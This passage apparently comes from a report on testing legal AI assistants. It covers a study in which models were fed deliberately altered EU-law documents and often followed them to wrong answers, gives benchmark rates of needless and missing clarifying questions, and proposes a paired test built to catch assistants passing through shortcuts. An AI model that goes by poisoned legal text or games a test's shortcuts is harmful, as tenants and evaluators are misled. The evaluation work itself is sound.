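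The Lab acknowledges that the source criteria are proxies, and they can mislead in either direction. A tax office passes the public interest test even when the user is disputing its bill, while a local housing lawyer's accurate article fails that test but passes the other two.

### Altering the law that a model reads

An assistant that retrieves documents needs some ability to notice when one is wrong. Molfetta and colleagues tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions on EU law. Each question was about how one legal act affects another, such as whether a regulation repeals, corrects or extends an earlier one. Seven models answered from memory, then with the two real documents, then with altered versions.

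The researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, make four kinds of change: moving effective dates, changing where a rule applied or what its exceptions were, altering which provision depended on or overrode another, and adding distracting material. The changes pointed towards a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models being tested to disregard text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

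| Model | From memory | Real documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Six of the seven models scored lower than that with the altered text, which means the text led them to the wrong answer rather than just confusing them. The three models that scored highest with real documents scored lowest with altered ones. The largest fall was on questions in which one act implicitly repealed another, where Gemini went from 98.8% correct to 4.7%.

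Molfetta and colleagues argue that law is more exposed to this problem than medicine, but their results only partly support this. GPT-OSS 120B still scored 54.8% on medical questions with altered text. However, the four smallest models scored lower in medicine than in law.

It isn't clear that a model should have rejected the false information. If a document gives a false effective date and nothing else on the page conflicts with it, only a model that remembers the true date could notice the error, and retrieval is supposed to replace memory. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, also had no search tool to check a second copy. The study is therefore stronger evidence of the danger of bad documents than of carelessness by the models. A search can return bad documents that nobody forged, such as an old copy of a statute or a summary that omits the exceptions.

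*CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test on Korean law, gives the model genuine statutory text that may not be enough to answer the question. In 123 of its 279 questions, the model receives a statute that doesn't answer the question, and in 107 it receives only some of the statutes it needs. In the other 49 it receives every statute it needs, and the correct response is that it needs no further law. Without those 49, a model could score well by always answering that it needs more.

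### Asking for the missing fact

*LexPilot* tests whether a model notices that the user has left something out. It includes two consultations based on each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, one complete and one without facts that had decided the case. In a preliminary study, eight law students and eight students without legal training read real cases and described them from memory. The students without legal training wrote messages almost as long as the law students' but included 68.1% of the facts that mattered, compared with 86.6% for the law students.

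The researchers then gave incomplete messages to three models without telling them to ask questions. The models explicitly flagged missing facts in only 4.2% to 7.3% of replies and simply predicted the outcome in 34.4% to 41.3%.

In the main test, ten models had instructions to ask questions when they needed to. They could still fail by asking about a complete case or by judging an incomplete one. The table shows five of the ten models.

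| Model | Asked although the case was complete | Judged although facts were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.1% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 51.9% | 27.8% |
| LawLLM-7B | 47.2% | 67.8% |

Even the best model asked a needless question in more than a third of complete cases. The instructions encouraged this because the researchers considered premature judgments more dangerous.

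Asking a question also helps only if it recovers the missing facts. The researchers scored predictions of the court's decision on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.646 with the complete case. On incomplete cases, it scored 0.431 without asking anything, 0.557 after a question that recovered the missing facts, and 0.386 after one that didn't.

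The missing facts in *LexPilot* were details of the dispute, such as who had paid for a house, and all the cases came from one legal system. *InsufficiencyBench* is more relevant to place, with 58 complete questions and 144 incomplete versions across 24 US jurisdictions. Practising attorneys labelled what was missing, and ten leading models had to identify it. The researchers scored them with F2, a version of F1 that penalises a missed fact more than a false alarm. No model scored above 0.46 out of 1. The models either hedged about everything or made up the missing fact without saying so, and none handled both complete and incomplete questions well.

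Both tests may overstate how well the models perform if real users are less helpful than the users in the tests. *LexPilot* used another AI model to play the user, and in a check that simulated user gave a correct and sufficient answer to 94.4% of direct questions. *DLawBench* (2026), which simulates whole consultations, found that models did worse when clients most needed guidance and sometimes based their analysis on a client's mistaken view of the law.

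### Source interest has no benchmark

No published benchmark appears to test whether a legal assistant considers what a publisher stands to gain. Several existing methods cover part of the problem. Stanford's public interest criterion lets a grader mark down a commercial source, but it doesn't show whether the source's interest affected the answer. The warrant record has a field for the type of source but none for what its publisher sells. Zhou and colleagues' rule for detecting undisclosed interests comes closest, but they have tested it only as logic, not on answers from real assistants.

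The best template for such a test is the experiment by Schuster and colleagues discussed earlier, which found that repetition can outweigh credibility. They gave models two tables about a fictional person, company or building that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They measured how likely a model was to choose each version, then attached a source to each table and measured again. The facts stayed the same, so any change came from the sources. They also showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position.

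The study's sources were governments, newspapers, social media users and private individuals, with no law firms or other companies, and none of the facts concerned law. When the researchers asked a model directly which source was more credible, its stated preference was the opposite of its behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Anyone extending the study to law firms should therefore observe how an assistant uses a firm's page and give little weight to its account of how it treats such pages.

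### A proposed paired test

This proposed test combines these methods, and nobody has run it. It uses pairs of questions that differ in only one fact. The assistant gets full credit only if it handles both correctly, so following a fixed habit, such as always giving California's rule, earns nothing.

| What changes | First version | Second version | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A deposit is unpaid after 45 days; the home was in California | The home was in New South Wales | Give each tenant the procedure for that place |
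| Date | A private landlord in England gave a section 21 notice on 20 April 2026 | The notice is dated 20 May 2026 | Explain that the first may still be valid and the second can't be |
| Location | The message names the state | The message names no place | Answer the first; ask about the second, or state the assumption |
| Publisher | A passage comes from a court's website | The same passage comes from a law firm's website | Give the same rule and describe each source honestly |
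| Conflict | A firm page and the statute both say 21 days | The firm page says 30 days and the statute 21 | Give 21 days both times |

Both tenants in the date pair ask on 10 June 2026, so only the date of the notice differs.

An assistant could pass each kind of pair by using a shortcut, so the test needs extra items to catch this. It could learn to change its answer whenever the place changes, so some pairs should use two places with the same rule. It could always ask for a location, so some questions, such as what "notice to quit" means, should have the same answer everywhere. It could also learn to always trust the statute over the firm, so in some of the conflicts the firm's page should correctly report a recent amendment that is missing from an outdated copy of the statute. To get these right, the assistant has to compare the dates and not just look at the type of publisher.

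The publisher pairs need two kinds of passage. If the passage gives a deadline and the statute is available, the firm's name should not change the rule the assistant states. If the passage says "You need a lawyer for this", the assistant should say whose advice it is and look for free help. Rewarding the assistant for always ignoring the publisher would make it worse at handling the second kind. The conflict pairs should also vary the number of firm pages, since three pages repeating "30 days" may change the assistant's answer when one page would not.

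The results need separate scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pair score | Share of pairs in which both answers are right |
| Missed questions | Among questions without a deciding fact, the share of answers that state a deadline, right or remedy as the user's own, without asking or naming the assumption |
| Needless questions | Among complete questions, the share of answers that ask for something the user already gave or that wouldn't change the answer |
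| Publisher effect | Share of pairs in which the stated rule changes with the publisher's name |
| Hidden interest | Share of answers that repeat a firm's advice to hire a lawyer without saying who gave it |
| Conflict errors | Share of conflicts in which the answer follows the text that isn't the law in force |

Any unsupported deadline stated as settled should also appear in a separate count, following the veto in the warrant protocol.

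### How a good average can hide a failure

Suppose two assistants take a test with 50 pairs of each kind, or 500 answers. All the numbers here are invented. An answer to a complete question counts as wrong if it asks for information the assistant doesn't need.

| Pairs | Answers | Assistant A, correct | Assistant B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Date | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Location | 100 | 55 | 55 |
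| Publisher | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| Conflict | 100 | 97 | 97 |
| **All** | **500** | **440 (88%)** | **440 (88%)** |

Both assistants have an overall accuracy of 88%, but their results on the location pairs differ. Assistant A answers all 50 complete questions but asks for the place in only 5 of the 50 that lack it. In the other 45, it states a deadline for a place the user never mentioned. Assistant B asks for the place in all 50 incomplete cases, but also in 45 of the 50 complete ones.

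Assistants A and B each get both halves right in 5 of the 50 location pairs, a pair score of 10%. A fails to ask 90% of the needed questions but asks no needless ones. B asks every needed question, but it also asks a needless one in 90% of the cases where the user has already given the location. A's developer needs to train it to ask when the location is missing, while B needs training to use what the user has already written.

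Which assistant is worse depends on how often users leave out the place and how harmful each error is. If one in five users leaves it out, then among 1,000 users A gives 180 an unsupported deadline and B asks 720 a needless question. A does more harm if one unsupported deadline is worse than four needless questions. That seems very likely for an eviction and less likely for a late parcel.

Fifty pairs are enough to expose a failure this large, but they could miss a rare one. If an assistant makes no errors in 50 independent attempts, its true error rate could still be about 6%. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 attempts without an error. Testers should also run each question several times, because the same assistant can answer differently on another day.

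### Who should grade the answers

Lawyers are the natural graders, but *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes expert legal review as slow and expensive. An AI grader is much cheaper and can be fairly accurate. In *LexPilot*, two legal experts checked 300 decisions by an AI grader, DeepSeek-R1. It matched their agreed view 92.7% of the time, compared with the 95.3% of cases in which the experts had agreed with each other. The AI grader was best at extracting a predicted verdict (96%) and worst at judging whether a question was aimed at the missing fact (89%).

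Warnings from a grader that is right 93% of the time are less reliable when the error is rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers contain an unsupported deadline, and the grader is 93% accurate on both good and bad answers. It catches 93 of the bad answers but also flags 133 of the 1,900 good ones. More than half of its warnings are false, and it still misses 7 dangerous answers. Experts should check every flagged answer and a sample of the rest. Taranukhin and Shwartz also want experts to confirm the labels on high-risk claims, because an AI grader can make the same mistakes as the assistant it grades.

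In a paired test, ordinary software can do part of the grading, such as marking an answer of 30 days wrong when the key gives 21. *PLawBench* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. An AI grader awards marks against a rubric, and code adds them up because language models make arithmetic mistakes.

If AI models favour government sources, an AI grader marking a publisher pair may give a higher mark to the answer that cites the court, even when both answers state the same rule. The tester should hide the publisher's name from the grader that judges whether the rule is right. A separate grader can judge whether the answer described the source honestly.

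Experts disagree too, particularly about unsettled law. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend recording the disagreement and reporting how often graders agree on each kind of label. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Interviewing Legal Experts on the Quality of AI Answers* describes another way to learn from disagreement. Housing lawyers, court staff and hotline workers compare two AI answers to a tenant's question and explain their choice aloud. Their preference can't establish that a deadline is correct, but their explanation may reveal a danger the scoring guide left out.

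### Old answer keys and changing web pages

An answer key can go out of date, as a law firm's article can. A 2024 key with California's old limit of five court days for answering eviction papers would mark today's correct answer of ten as wrong. Each test item therefore needs a date, a stored copy of the law on that date and someone responsible for reviewing it. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest keeping the old item as a test of past law and adding a new one for the current rule, which also creates a date pair.

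Testers have good reasons to use both stored pages and the live web. With a stored collection, every assistant reads the same documents, and the tester can set the date and plant a conflict safely. Planting one on the live web would mean publishing a false legal page that a real tenant might find. But a stored collection doesn't test a product's own search, where many errors about place begin.

A live test measures what users get, but the results can change between the two halves of a pair. The tester should run both halves close together, alternate which goes first, and save each page the assistant cites. Otherwise, the tester could mistake the effect of a court updating a page overnight for the effect of changing the place.

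Test questions that omit a location can also give misleading results on live products, because the product may infer where the user is. A tester in Chicago might then get a correct answer about Illinois to a message that names no state. Testers should use new accounts with no saved history and send the same message from several places. If the answer changes with the connection and doesn't name the state it assumes, the assistant has failed that test question.

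Developers may train models on published questions, so a tester should keep some items private. Pairing places makes new items easy to produce. Twenty questions, each answered for ten places, yield up to 900 pairs, although some will compare places with the same rule. A lawyer has to check only the 200 underlying answers, but must recheck them whenever one of the ten places changes its law.
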